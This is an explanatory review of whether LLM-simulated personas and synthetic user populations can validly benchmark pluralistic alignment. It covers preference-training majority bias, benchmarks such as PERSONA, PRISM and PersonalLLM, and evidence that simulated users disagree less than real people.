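# Can Synthetic User Populations Validly Benchmark Pluralistic Alignment?

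## Pluralistic alignment, simulated users and what a valid benchmark must get right

AI alignment research tries to steer the behaviour of AI systems towards human intentions and values. Pluralistic alignment is the branch that tries to make these systems serve or represent people whose values and preferences differ, since two people who ask a chatbot the same question may want different answers. Researchers need to test whether their methods succeed, but real users are expensive to recruit and hard to bring back. Many researchers therefore test on simulated users, which are language models that answer, converse or judge in the role of a particular person, based on a written description called a persona. A set of simulated users that stands for a real population is a synthetic population. What the simulation gets right about real people determines whether a good score from a synthetic population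 means that they would like the method too.

### Why preference training favours the majority

Developers shape a chatbot's behaviour largely through preference training. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, break the standard procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), into three steps. First, people pick the better of two responses to a prompt, which yields a preference pair. Next, a separate reward model is trained to give every response a number r, such that the probability of someone preferring response y to response y′ is σ(r(y) − r(y′)), where the logistic function σ turns any difference into a probability. Finally, developers train the chatbot to produce high-reward responses, with a penalty of strength β for drifting from the starting model. A popular shortcut, direct preference optimisation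 (DPO), skips the reward model and targets the same optimum.

This procedure does not use the identity of the person who made each comparison. Slocum and colleagues show that if a share p of raters prefers response y, the optimal chatbot produces y with a probability proportional to π_ref(y) · p^(1/β), where π_ref(y) is the starting model's probability of producing it. Developers typically set β between 0.01 and 0.1, which raises p to a power between 10 and 100. If raters split 80/20, β is 0.1 and the starting model is equally likely to produce either response, the odds become 4 to the 10th power, or about a million to one, and the majority's response appears 99.9999 per cent of the time. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) gives an example with a narrower majority, in which 60 per cent of annotators like direct answers and 40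 per cent like careful caveats. Under the same conditions, the formula produces direct answers 98.3 per cent of the time. Real training runs move towards this optimum but may not reach it.

Such a model does not necessarily serve even the "average" user, though researchers often say it does. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) proves that anonymous comparisons from people with differing preferences cannot reveal the true average reward. DPO instead follows the Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how often it beats the others. A response that many people slightly prefer can therefore beat one that fewer people strongly prefer.

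There is still a case for some averaging. In the dataset that Slocum and colleagues trained on, raters disagreed with one another 37 per cent of the time, and much of that disagreement is probably due to carelessness or chance. Leaning towards the majority filters out such noise, but the procedure cannot distinguish carelessness from a difference in values.

### Three ways to be pluralistic

*Position* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024), a research agenda for the field, distinguishes three ways a model might be pluralistic. Overton pluralism, named after the Overton window, the range of political views the public finds acceptable, means covering all the reasonable answers to a question in one response. Steerable pluralism means faithfully reflecting whatever perspective, value or group the user specifies. Distributional pluralism means giving each answer as often as a stated population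 does.

Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, illustrate all three kinds of pluralism with the question of whether the city should expand car-free streets. Suppose half the residents want broad expansion, 30 per cent want expansion with exemptions and 20 per cent want to keep current access. An Overton response presents all three positions. A steerable model, told to put access for people with limited mobility first, explains that priority and reasons from it, perhaps to support exemptions. A distributional model, asked 100 times to choose one position, chooses broad expansion about 50 times, expansion with exemptions about 30 times and current access about 20 times.

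A model can manage one of these forms and fail at the others. The Overton response doesn't show how many residents hold each view, and a model that reacts strongly to a demographic label may be reproducing a stereotype. Not every form is desirable in every setting, either. Sorensen and colleagues say the randomness of distributional pluralism would be unwelcome in customer support, for example.

They also tested how tuning affects distributional pluralism by comparing models' answers to survey questions with people's answers, before and after tuning. They used Jensen–Shannon distance, which is zero when two distributions are identical. For the 13-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2, the distance from American respondents rose from 0.37 to 0.53, and from Japanese respondents from 0.40 to 0.55. The distance rose for every model they tried on these questions, though GPT-3's fell on a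 personality test. Some of the tuned models had gone through ordinary fine-tuning and not RLHF, so the comparison does not show that preference training alone caused the increase. The result is still a concern for simulation, because the models that play simulated users have usually been tuned too.

Much work in this area concerns personalisation, which Wu and Bodhwani treat as related to pluralism but not as a fourth form of it. A pooled model learns from everyone's preferences together and is the same for all users, while a personalised model adapts its responses to each user. The gain from personalisation is how much higher users rate the personalised model than the pooled one, so estimating it requires someone to rate both.

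### From silicon samples to simulated users

The idea of using a language model in place of a survey respondent slightly predates ChatGPT. In *Out of One, Many*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2022) used GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, to simulate participants in the American National Election Studies, a long-running survey of US voters. They turned each participant's answers into a short first-person backstory giving race, gender, age, ideology, party, church attendance and a few other facts. GPT-3 then completed a sentence such as "In 2016, I voted for". They called the resulting set of artificial respondents, one for each human participant, a silicon sample. They proposed the term algorithmic fidelity for the degree to which a model reproduces the relations between ideas, attitudes and backgrounds in real subpopulations.

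The silicon sample's vote shares were fairly close to the survey's. In 2012 it gave Mitt Romney 39.1 per cent of the two-party vote, against 40.4 per cent among the human respondents. It gave Donald Trump 43.2 per cent in 2016, against 47.7 per cent in the survey, and 47.2 per cent in 2020, against 41.2 per cent. Argyle and colleagues call these differences relatively small, but a pollster might disagree, because the 2020 difference reduced Joe Biden's lead among these respondents from 17.6 points to 5.6.

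GPT-3's vote matched that of the individual it was simulating in 85 to 89 per cent of cases. Agreement reached 97 per cent for strong partisans, whose backstories nearly state the answer. For pure independents it ranged from 53 to 62 per cent, compared with about 50 for random guessing. The paper did not claim that the model could simulate a specific individual.

One of their studies cost only $29 to run on GPT-3, so the appeal is plain. In *Frontiers in Making up People*, a sceptical account of silicon sampling, Recht (2026) counts hundreds of research papers and several startups devoted to the method.

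Builders of alignment benchmarks have a further reason to use simulated users, which Castricato, Lile and colleagues (2024) make central to their case in *PERSONA*, a benchmark built on 1,586 synthetic Americans. A recorded human rating applies to one particular response, so old ratings cannot judge the new responses that a new model writes. Researchers must either call the same people back or predict what those people would have said. Simulated users can supply these predictions at any time, and they can give next year's model the same test as this year's, provided the model behind them does not change. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) warn in *Arti-"fickle" Intelligence* that companies alter and withdraw their models as they please.

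### PRISM: a record of real disagreement

Much of the human data that researchers can compare with such simulations comes from *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024). The team recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries through Prolific, an online platform for paid research participants. Between 22 November and 22 December 2023, participants held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models and gave 68,371 ratings.

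Each participant first completed a survey, answering demographic questions, briefly describing their values and writing a "constitution", a statement in their own words of how an AI model should behave. Participants then normally held six conversations: two on any subject, two on something important to their values and two on something controversial in their community or country. Up to four models replied to the opening message. The participant rated each reply on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which the researchers recorded as a score from 1 to 100 without showing the number. The highest-scoring model continued the conversation, giving two replies at each later turn. The researchers told all the models to stay within 50 words so that participants would not rate replies by their length.

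The resulting dataset links every score to a profile of the person who gave it, and it shows considerable disagreement. Participants broadly agreed that factual, fluent and helpful answers matter, with mean importance ratings of 86 to 89 out of 100, but they disagreed about whether a model should reflect their own values, with a mean of 54 and answers spread across the scale. In the US sample, even the most popular model had only a 45 per cent chance of being a participant's first choice among the four shown. Rankings also varied by region. Llama-7b ranked seven places lower among participants in Asia than it did overall, and mistral-7b ranked seven places higher among those in Africa.

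PRISM has limits as a standard of comparison. The sample skews White, Western and educated, and everyone took part in English. Census-matched samples of 300 people each from the United Kingdom and the United States make up about 40 per cent of the total. Because participants wrote their own prompts, two people seldom rated the same response, which makes it harder to separate differences in taste from differences in topic. The human ranking is also unstable in small samples. When Kirk and colleagues repeatedly drew 100 participants at random, the collective preference was spread almost evenly over the top ten models. The 21 models date from 2023, and to test newer ones on the same people, researchers must recruit those people again, as Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) did in *PRISM-X* with 530 of the original 1,500. The original task took 70 minutes on average at £9 an hour, so participants'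 pay alone came to nearly £16,000.

### Five things a synthetic population might get right

Survey researchers now ask which feature of the human data a simulation should reproduce. Argyle and colleagues (2025) list several separate targets: the average answer, the variance, the effect of a stimulus, the attitudes of a subgroup and the answer of one person. They think success on one is unlikely to imply success on the others. A benchmark for pluralistic alignment needs a slightly different list because its purpose is to compare methods.

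The coarsest target is the topline, the overall share or average for the whole population. GPT-3's vote shares were toplines. The next target is the spread of answers around the topline. Variance collapse occurs when simulated answers are less spread out than those of the people they stand for. Individual fidelity is how well a simulated user predicts the answers of the one real person it copies. Its ceiling is human self-consistency, since people do not fully agree with themselves when asked twice or in two ways. Ranking validity means that the benchmark ranks methods in the same order as real users would. The last target is the size of a gain, so a ten-point advantage among simulated users should also be ten points among people.

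Wu and Bodhwani give a small example in which a simulation gets the overall result right but both groups wrong. Two groups of equal size choose between responses A and B. In the first group 80 per cent of people prefer A, and in the second 20 per cent do. The simulation swaps these two figures, so it still correctly reports that 50 per cent of people overall prefer A.

The table shows the share of users who get the response they want from two assistants. The pooled assistant gives everyone response A, and the personalised assistant gives each group the response that most of its real members prefer. The table also includes a second simulation, which gets the direction of the difference between the groups right but exaggerates its size.

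| | Group 1 prefers A | Group 2 prefers A | Topline for A | Simulated user matches its real person | Pooled assistant | Personalised assistant | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | 80% | 20% | 50% | n/a | 50% | 80% | +30 points |
| Reversed simulation | 20% | 80% | 50% | 32% | 50% | 20% | −30 points |
| Exaggerated simulation | 95% | 5% | 50% | 77% | 50% | 95% | +45 points |

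The topline and the overall spread are correct in every row, since half of all answers are A. But the reversed simulation ranks the worse assistant first, and the exaggerated one overstates the gain by half, though it ranks the two correctly. The exaggerated simulation also predicts individuals better than a simulation with exactly the right shares in each group would. If answers within a group fell at random, the simulation with the right shares would match only 68 per cent of people. Always guessing the group's favourite answer would match more of them but would reproduce their disagreements poorly.

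A simulation that often misjudges individuals may still rank methods correctly if its errors affect every method equally. Kirk and colleagues found roughly this pattern in PRISM-X. Neither a poor score for individual fidelity nor a good aggregate result is therefore enough to determine whether a ranking is valid.

### Validity belongs to a use

Whether a synthetic population is valid therefore depends on the conclusion drawn from its scores. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) borrows an account from educational testing in which validity is a property of the interpretation or use of a score, not of the test. A score supports a conclusion only together with further assumptions, and validation means examining those assumptions. The paper describes four steps: stating the conclusion, listing the conditions under which it would follow from the scores, gathering evidence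 for and against each condition, and narrowing the conclusion to what the evidence supports.

Suppose we conclude that users like method A better than method B. One condition for this conclusion to be valid is that the simulated users' errors do not favour A. If A writes longer answers and simulated users reward length more than people do, the condition fails, however well the same simulated users reproduce an opinion poll, because the poll tests a different condition. A rival account treats validity as a property of the instrument itself, which depends on whether the thing being measured causes the score. Freiesleben and Zezulka regard the two accounts as compatible, but only the first gives a benchmark's user something to check.

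The standard of proof also depends on how the results are used. Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026), in *This human study did not involve human subjects*, distinguish exploratory research, where a simulation helps to choose what to test next on people, from confirmatory research, where the simulated result is itself the evidence. A laboratory that uses simulated users to discard the weakest of ten training recipes can tolerate an error in the size of the gain and some misordering of the mid-ranked recipes. If it publishes the winning margin as a fact about its customers, that margin must be accurate for those customers in particular.

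Many studies do not clearly define whom their synthetic personas represent. *Whose Personae?* (2025), a review of 63 experiments with such personas, found that 43 per cent targeted an undifferentiated "general population" and only 35 per cent explicitly discussed representativeness. Without a defined population, researchers cannot choose the real people whose answers would test the personas.

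## How a benchmark is built from synthetic personas

Testing an alignment method on simulated users requires a description of each user, a record of their preferences and a judge for the responses of new models. PERSONA, a benchmark of 1,586 synthetic Americans by Castricato and colleagues, is a useful example because later projects borrowed its prompts and procedure.

### From a census record to a persona

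The team wanted personas that resemble the US population. Published census tables mostly count one attribute at a time, so they do not show how often particular ages, jobs and incomes occur together. The team therefore started from the American Community Survey's Public Use Microdata Sample, the Census Bureau's file of anonymised individual answers. They sampled attributes that seldom contradict one another, then had OpenAI's GPT-4 look for remaining contradictions, such as a child earning hundreds of thousands of dollars. This step removed about 8.5 per cent of the profiles. It may also have removed some real but unusual people, since GPT-4 can only judge plausibility.

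Census records contain nothing about personality. The team thought it important to include because marketing research links psychological attributes to people's decisions. They drew scores for the Big Five traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism) using probabilities from a standard questionnaire, and took core values, quirks and mannerisms from a hand-picked list. GPT-4 then filled in open-ended details such as lifestyle, because simple rules could not produce combinations of details that were consistent with the rest of the persona.

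The full list has 33 attributes. One published example is a 73-year-old retired manager, born in the Philippines, with an income of $178,900, who gardens, talks with her hands and votes Democrat. Another is a ten-year-old girl who hums while concentrating and is "Too young to have political views". Every persona contributes the same number of preferences, so the girl's count as much as the manager's, even though the benchmark consists of controversial questions.

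Castricato and colleagues found that the personas' demographics closely matched the census. That check cannot cover party, ideology or religion, because the American Community Survey has no questions about them. These attributes were therefore invented and added to the profiles later, and they probably matter more than income or household type when someone judges an answer about abortion or immigration.

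### From a question to a preference pair

The questions came from the opening messages of PRISM's 8,011 conversations. The team dropped messages that lacked a question mark, had fewer than five words, or were rated by GPT-4 as unlikely to divide opinion. This left 3,868 prompts, with 3,000 for training and 868 held out to test whether a method works on new questions. Because the filter favors controversial questions, a method may improve results more on these prompts than on ordinary requests for a recipe or a piece of code.

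The team then drew personas and prompts independently. PRISM's participants had chosen their own topics, so the topic revealed something about the person. If mostly religious people asked about abortion, for instance, a model could learn to give religious answers to every question about abortion without learning anything about the user. Independent draws remove this shortcut and test each kind of persona across the full range of topics. They also create some unnatural pairings, since the ten-year-old may well receive a question about pensions.

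Castricato and colleagues used GPT-4 to create each preference pair. GPT-4 first answered the prompt without seeing the persona, and the team treated the result as an answer for a "representative" user. GPT-4 then received the persona, criticised its own answer from that person's point of view and rewrote it. The team recorded the rewrite as preferred and the first answer as rejected. They chose this method over sampling several responses and having the persona pick one, because heavily tuned models tend to give similar responses, none of which may suit a persona with minority views.

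The rewrite received this label without any judge, human or simulated, choosing between the two answers. When GPT-4 later played the persona, it picked the rewrite 96 per cent of the time. This shows that GPT-4 can recognise its own writing when it acts as a judge, but a real person with the same profile might choose differently. The team used a single model throughout to avoid confusing a model's general ability with its fit to the user, and to score new models by the same preferences that had generated the data.

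The team's published rewriting instructions forbid any mention of the persona's attributes, which stops GPT-4 from simply reciting the profile. For all 1,586 personas, the critique prompt also includes the sentence "The demographic prefers short answers", and the revision prompt requires fewer tokens (the word fragments that models process) than the original. This gives every persona the same preference for brevity. Wherever GPT-4 followed the length rule, the preferred response is the shorter one, so a pooled model could match the labels better just by writing briefly for everyone.

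Each persona received 150 training prompts, with one preference pair for each. Of these pairs, 100 are for training and 50 are for testing on familiar questions. Another 50 pairs use held-out prompts. The total is therefore

1,586 × (100 + 50 + 50) = 317,200 pairs,

half of them for training and half for testing. On average, each of the 3,000 training prompts went to 79 personas. But every persona has its own rewrite, so the data do not show how two personas would choose between the same two responses, and their disagreement has to be inferred.

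### One persona and one question, start to finish

Suppose, for example, that the census sample produces a 61-year-old widow in Ohio who drives a school bus, has a high-school diploma and earns $31,000 a year. GPT-4 finds no contradictions in this profile and keeps it. The personality draw gives her high conscientiousness and low openness, and the list of quirks adds a habit of keeping every receipt. Later steps add moderate politics, a Methodist faith and evenings spent on crosswords.

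A separate draw picks the question "Should the government raise the retirement age?" It passed the filters because it has seven words, ends with a question mark, and is something people disagree about. Without seeing the widow's profile, GPT-4 writes a 150-word response. The response weighs longer lives and the cost of pensions against tiring jobs and the shorter lives of poorer people, without making a recommendation.

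GPT-4 now receives the profile and writes a critique of the answer. The critique praises the passage on tiring jobs as suited to someone who drives for a living, but describes the budget argument as remote and the whole answer as too long. The 70-word revision begins with people whose work wears them out and suggests letting them retire earlier, without mentioning buses or widowhood. The benchmark stores this revision as the widow's preferred response and the 150-word answer as the one she rejects.

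A real bus driver of 61 might worry more about the pension fund running out of money, or might want to hear both sides. The stored preference is GPT-4's guess about how a person's job and age affect their views on pensions, combined with the general instruction to be brief. To test a new model, researchers have it answer the question, and a language model given the widow's profile judges whether the answer suits her. SynthLabs' *PERSONA Bench*, the software released with the paper, packages tests of this kind.

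### Letting simulated users choose

Other builders have simulated users choose between responses, which allows two users to disagree about the same pair. Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, needed such disagreements for their method, PReF. It represents user i's reward for response y to prompt x as a weighted sum:

r_i(x, y) = λ_i1 φ_1(x, y) + λ_i2 φ_2(x, y) + … + λ_iJ φ_J(x, y).

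The functions φ are the same for everyone and might measure formality or length, while the weights λ express how much user i cares about each. Once the method has learned the functions, it needs only a few choices from a new user to estimate that user's weights. Learning the functions, though, requires many users' choices on the same pairs of responses, which PRISM does not contain.

Shenfeld and colleagues built two sets of simulated users. For the simpler set, called Attributes, they listed seven pairs of opposed traits, such as verbose or concise and formal or informal. Each user has one trait from each of two pairs. There are 21 ways to choose the pairs and four trait combinations for each, which makes 84 users. GPT-4o played each user and chose between two responses to each of 100 prompts. Its instructions named the two traits to prefer, so it did not have to infer preferences from a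 life story. These users are good for testing whether an algorithm can recover known preferences. They also suit PReF particularly well, because the method assumes that tastes vary along a few shared dimensions and the team built these users from seven.

The second set uses the survey profiles of PRISM's 1,500 real participants. For each of 2,262 controversial prompts, the team took an existing response from PRISM and had Qwen 2.5, an open model from Alibaba, rewrite it for one randomly chosen participant. They adapted PERSONA's critique and revision prompts but left out the demand for short answers. GPT-4o then role-played 50 randomly chosen participants for each pair, choosing between the original and rewritten responses as each participant. It saw the responses in both orders because judges sometimes favour whichever comes first. This produced about 110,000 judgements, roughly 3 per cent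 of the 3.4 million needed to cover every participant and pair.

Here the 50 simulated users can reject the rewrite, which cannot happen in PERSONA's stored pairs, and they can disagree with one another about it. But the labels don't use the real participants' ratings. GPT-4o made all the choices and was told to judge which response is better for the given user and ignore which is better in general.

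### Setting the amount of disagreement

A builder who controls the users also controls how much they disagree. *FSPO* (Singh, Hsu and colleagues, 2025) sets that level deliberately. It trains a model to infer a user's tastes from a few earlier choices, using data meant to carry over to real people. The idea comes from robotics, where engineers train a robot in many varied simulations so that the real world seems like one more variation. This training needs users who are diverse but have enough in common for the model to transfer what it learns from one to another.

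Singh and colleagues constructed users for three tasks. In the first, users want reviews of films and books that are positive or negative, and concise or verbose. In the second, they want explanations suited to their education, with five levels in the easy version and 550 users with varied expertise in the hard one. The third, Roleplay, uses general questions from 1,500 personas, 30 for each combination of age, location and gender. Some questions could come from anyone, while others are specific to a group, such as an older person's question about retirement. The questions cover topics like travel and cooking and avoid contested values, so these users test a milder kind of pluralism than PERSONA's.

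To obtain varied responses for Roleplay, the team had language models list several viewpoints on a question and then write an answer from each. A model given the persona's description picked the better of two answers. It judged every pair twice, with the order reversed the second time, and the team discarded pairs on which its choice changed. This removes choices that depended on the order of the answers, but it may also remove close calls on which a real user would hesitate.

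Short persona descriptions often did not determine which answer the persona would prefer. A persona without any dietary information might favour vegan cakes in one pair and a steakhouse in the next. The team therefore had GPT-4o pick an answer at random whenever the description was insufficient, then add a detail to the description that would lead a later judge to the same choice.

The labels became far more predictable. Singh and colleagues measured their entropy, which is zero when a judge always gives the same answer and 0.69 nats when it is equally likely to give either of two answers. The entropy fell from 0.64 to 0.13 nats, equivalent to going from a 66/34 split to about 97/3. The team also checked how often users disagreed with one another and regenerated the data when the rate was too high. This may be sensible for training, but a benchmark with such users cannot show how much real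 people disagree, because its builders set the level of disagreement.

Zollo, Siah and colleagues (2024), in *PersonalLLM*, control disagreement with a single number and use no personas at all. They considered demographic personas reductive, and they wanted to avoid GPT-4 as a judge because it is expensive and changes over time. Their users are mixtures of ten existing reward models. If RM_b is the score from reward model b and w_ib is the weight that user i gives it, the user's own score is

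R_i(x, y) = w_i1 RM_1(x, y) + … + w_i10 RM_10(x, y).

Suppose there are two reward models. Response A scores 2 from the first and −1 from the second, while response B scores 1 and 3. A user who weights the models 0.9 and 0.1 gives A 1.7 and B 1.2, and so prefers A. A user who weights them 0.7 and 0.3 gives A 1.1 and B 1.6, and so prefers B.

Zollo and colleagues drew the weights from a Dirichlet distribution, which generates sets of positive numbers that add up to one. Its parameter α determines how alike the users are. When α is very small, each user's preferences nearly match those of one of the ten reward models, and when it is large, all users have similar mixtures. The team set α to 0.05 for its 1,000 test users. The expected sum of a user's squared weights is then 0.7, on a scale from 0.1 for an equal mixture of all ten models to 1 for complete reliance on one. Most of these users therefore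 rely heavily on a single reward model.

The benchmark has 10,402 prompts, each with eight answers from strong language models. The team expected the reward models to agree on which answers were good or bad but to differ in choosing among good ones. They did differ, with one answer winning a majority of users on only about half of the prompts. When the team instead gave a single reward model 500 personas from PersonaHub, a large collection of model-written personas, one answer won a majority on close to 90 per cent.

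More disagreement does not make these users more like people, and Zollo and colleagues do not claim "a high-fidelity depiction of human behavior". They compare their benchmark with ImageNet, an image-recognition dataset that led to progress in real applications even though distinguishing its 120 dog breeds was not a very realistic task. The analogy supports using PersonalLLM to develop algorithms. It gives less support to treating the size of a gain on the benchmark as an estimate of the gain for real users, since no particular person corresponds to a given set of weights.

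### Writing the preference down in advance

Some benchmarks published in 2026 keep PERSONA's idea of building the preference into the data. In *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), every item consists of a query, a user profile, a chosen response and a rejected one. The chosen response follows a list of criteria tailored to the user, and the rejected response violates them. This contrast is sharper than PERSONA's, where the rejected response is neutral. The benchmark tests reward models, scoring each by the share of items on which it ranks the chosen response higher.

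*Adaptive Personalization Under Preference Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) extends the idea to conversations over several sessions. A language model expands a PersonaHub entry into a life story with explicit preferences in 6 to 12 of 20 areas of life, and schedules changes to those preferences. Another model plays the person turn by turn. Three judges from different laboratories then mark what each message reveals about the user, without seeing the true preferences. A program checks the assistant's beliefs about the user against the scripted preferences, so the judges' own tastes don't affect that part of the score. The test therefore measures how well an assistant discovers what an invented person wants.

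### Starting from survey answers

The remaining designs take their personas from people who answered a survey. *MTPA* (Tehenan, Chamoun and Vlachos, 2025) samples 50,000 respondents from the World Values Survey, the European Values Study and the US General Social Survey, and describes each by up to 33 traits, 10 demographic and 23 about values. One profile is a 32-year-old woman in India who considers family very important, opposes the death penalty and would not like heavy drinkers as neighbours.

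MTPA tells the tested model to answer as this woman, then gives it existing tests of truthfulness, social bias and knowledge of cultural norms. It scores the answers against the tests' fixed answer keys rather than simulating what she would prefer. The result is the difference between the model's scores with and without the persona. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 0.900 without personas to 0.788 with them, while GPT-5's rose from 0.800 to 0.865.

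Such a fall is hard to interpret. If the real woman holds a misconception, a model that portrays her well should give the wrong answer, and would be marked down for it. MTPA can show that a persona changes a model's behaviour, but not whether the woman would be better served. *Benchmarking Pluralistic Alignment Through Persona-Conditioned Behavioral Evaluation*, a 2026 paper, has the same limitation. It adapts an existing benchmark to personas of varied backgrounds and reports that some models drift by almost 12 per cent from their baseline.

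*PLURAL* (Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues, 2026) takes both the persona and the preference from survey records. It uses 100 respondents from each of 20 countries and only the questions about what people ought to do or value, sorted into 41 groups. For each respondent and group of questions, a language model turned the recorded answers into an everyday dilemma with two responses, one in line with the answers and one against them. For someone who had rated family above work, the dilemma might be about a promotion in a distant city. The dataset has about 500,000 preference pairs.

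PLURAL is mainly a training dataset. To evaluate the trained models, Agarwal and colleagues had GPT-5 Mini score responses against published cultural profiles of five countries, and they asked 176 people in India, Brazil and Japan which of two responses was more typical of their country's values. That question concerns a national average, so someone can answer it accurately and still prefer the other response.

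| Design | Source of the persona | Source of the preference | Judge of new responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| PERSONA, Castricato and colleagues | Census attributes plus invented details | GPT-4's rewrite, assumed preferred | Language model given the persona |
| PReF Attributes, Shenfeld and colleagues | Two assigned traits | GPT-4o's choice in role | Language model in role |
| PReF with PRISM, Shenfeld and colleagues | Real participants' profiles | GPT-4o's choice in role | Language model in role |
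| FSPO Roleplay, Singh and colleagues | Invented from age, location and gender | Language model's choice, with the persona extended to fit | Language model given the persona |
| PersonalLLM, Zollo and colleagues | None | Weighted mix of ten reward models | The same weighted mix |
| *Personalized RewardBench* | User profile | Response written to meet the user's criteria | None; the built-in label is the answer key |
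| *Adaptive Personalization Under Preference Epistemic Uncertainty* | Expanded PersonaHub entry | Written plan | Written plan, with three models as annotators |
| MTPA, Tehenan and colleagues | Survey respondents | None | Answer keys of existing tests |
| PLURAL, Agarwal and colleagues | Survey respondents | Language model's extension of recorded answers | GPT-5 Mini and people in three countries |

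A realistic persona does not guarantee a realistic preference. PReF's second set uses the profiles of real PRISM participants, but GPT-4o made their choices. PLURAL's preferences are closer to the evidence because they start from what a respondent said, but a language model still had to guess how a stated value applies to a new dilemma. None of the designs takes its preferences from people's own choices between chatbot responses. Wu and Bodhwani warn against treating a synthetic persona as equivalent to a measured population, and their survey distinguishes the two. Of the 70 works they reviewed, 29 specified both a pluralistic objective and a human reference population grounded in data.

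## Why simulated users disagree less than real people

A benchmark for pluralistic alignment needs users who match real people in how much they disagree and in who disagrees with whom. Most simulated users fall short on at least one of these. Their answers usually vary less than those of the people they represent, a problem called variance collapse. The disagreement that remains is mostly between users with different personas, whereas real people who fit the same description often disagree with each other.

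### Disagreement within groups and between them

Variance measures how widely answers spread, as the average squared distance from the mean. If we divide a population into groups, its total variance splits exactly into two parts:

total variance = average variance within groups + variance between the groups' averages,

with each group counted in proportion to its size. The formula also works for personas if we treat everyone who fits a persona as one group. The profile of the widowed bus driver in Ohio might fit a dozen real women, and they would not all prefer the same answer about pensions.

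Suppose two groups of equal size choose between response 1 and response 2. Among real users, 60 per cent of group A and 45 per cent of group B prefer response 1. Among simulated users, the shares are 95 and 10 per cent. If we score response 1 as 1 and response 2 as 0, the variance within a group is p(1 − p), where p is the share of the group that prefers response 1.

| | Real people | Simulated users |
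|---|---|---|
| Topline for response 1 | 52.5% | 52.5% |
| Average variance within groups | 0.2438 | 0.0688 |
| Variance between groups | 0.0056 | 0.1806 |
| Total variance | 0.2494 | 0.2494 |
| Chance that two members of the same group disagree | 49% | 14% |
| Chance that members of different groups disagree | 51% | 86% |

The simulation reproduces the overall result and the total variance, but it moves most of the disagreement from within the groups to between them. The difference between the groups accounts for 2 per cent of the variance among real people and 72 per cent among simulated users. Someone who knows which group a real person belongs to can guess that person's choice correctly 57.5 per cent of the time, compared with 92.5 per cent for a simulated user.

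The total variances match because the topline of a two-way choice determines its variance. Benchmarks built from preference pairs record two-way choices, so checking their total variance adds nothing to checking the topline. Researchers have to check the two parts of the variance separately.

On longer scales, total variance can shrink, but it can also look normal when the distribution of answers is unrealistic. In *Can Open-Weight Large Language Models (LLMs) Simulate Human Survey Populations?* (2026), a model without a persona put 60 per cent of its answers on the midpoint of a five-point scale and the rest on the two endpoints. The variance was still similar to that in the other conditions, because endpoints lie far from the mean. Entropy, which measures how evenly answers use the available options, revealed the problem, at 1.24 bits for the model and 2.20 for the human population.

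### How much disagreement goes missing

In 2023, researchers gave GPT-3.5 the profiles of 7,530 respondents to the American National Election Studies and had it rate how warmly each person felt towards 16 parties and social groups, from 0 to 100. The averages were roughly right, but many of the ratings varied too little. For the gap between people's feelings towards their own party and the other one, the standard deviation was 16.1 points in the simulation and 31.4 among real respondents. The simulation also exaggerated how much this gap had grown since 2012. Someone planning a survey on that growth would have recruited 33 people based on the simulated figures, but almost ten times as many based on the human ones.

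GPT-3.5 is long obsolete, and its personas contained only about ten facts. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) gave the method a much better chance. They gave GPT-4.1 each person's answers to over 500 questions about demographics, personality, cognitive ability and economic preferences, creating a "digital twin" to simulate that person. Then 1,784 of these people took part in 19 new preregistered studies, and their twins answered the same questions. The studies covered 164 outcomes, such as attitudes to hiring algorithms and willingness to share misinformation.

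The twins' answers had a smaller standard deviation than the humans' on 154 of the 164 outcomes, and the difference was statistically significant for 140 of them. The twins' answers were also closer to the generic model's than to those of the people they simulated. On a scale from 0 to 1, a twin's answer differed on average by 0.252 from its own human's, but by only 0.175 from the answer GPT-4.1 gave with no persona and 0.132 from the one it gave with just 14 demographic facts. On questions with a correct answer, the twins tended to get it right, which removed the differences in knowledge found among people.

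Peng and colleagues measured individual accuracy as one minus the average error as a share of the scale. The full twins scored 0.748, the demographic personas 0.746 and the model without a persona 0.734. Random answers scored 0.629, so the full twins did only about 0.12 better than chance. The full twins' 500 answers helped more with telling people apart. The average correlation between simulated and human answers was 0.197 for the full twins, 0.145 for the demographic personas and 0.080 without a persona.

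An example from the paper shows how correlation can improve while accuracy stays the same. Two people with similar demographics rate their lack of control over life at 2 and 4 out of 7. Their demographic personas both answer 3, missing by one point each. Their full twins answer 3 and 5, which also miss by one point each but put the two people in the right order. A benchmark that compares users with one another could make some use of that order, though a correlation of about 0.2 is weak.

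The language model is only part of the problem. Peng and colleagues also trained a conventional prediction program on the real answers of up to 650 people to each new question, using the same personal data. The correlation between its predictions and other participants' answers stayed below 0.29. Even 500 answers from one person therefore seem to contain little information about how that person will respond to an unfamiliar question.

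Suchecki and Florès (2026) measured the two parts of variance most directly, in *Answering the persona, not the person*. They drew 14,000 respondents from the European Social Survey, 500 from each of 28 countries. Each persona listed 31 of a respondent's own survey answers: the country, nine facts about the person's life and 21 ratings of personal values. For each persona, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini then answered 15 other survey questions on subjects such as trust, immigration, climate change and religion. Suchecki and Florès used a regression to predict the answers from the 31 attributes, separately for the real respondents and for each model. The table gives all variances as a proportion of the total variance among real respondents, averaged over the questions.

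| | Real respondents | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total variance | 1.000 | 0.872 | 0.615 |
| Variance the persona explains | 0.192 | 0.617 | 0.468 |
| Variance the persona does not explain | 0.808 | 0.255 | 0.147 |
| Share giving the most common answer | 29.8% | 46.5% | 45.6% |
| Correlation with the matched person's answer | n/a | 0.28 | 0.26 |

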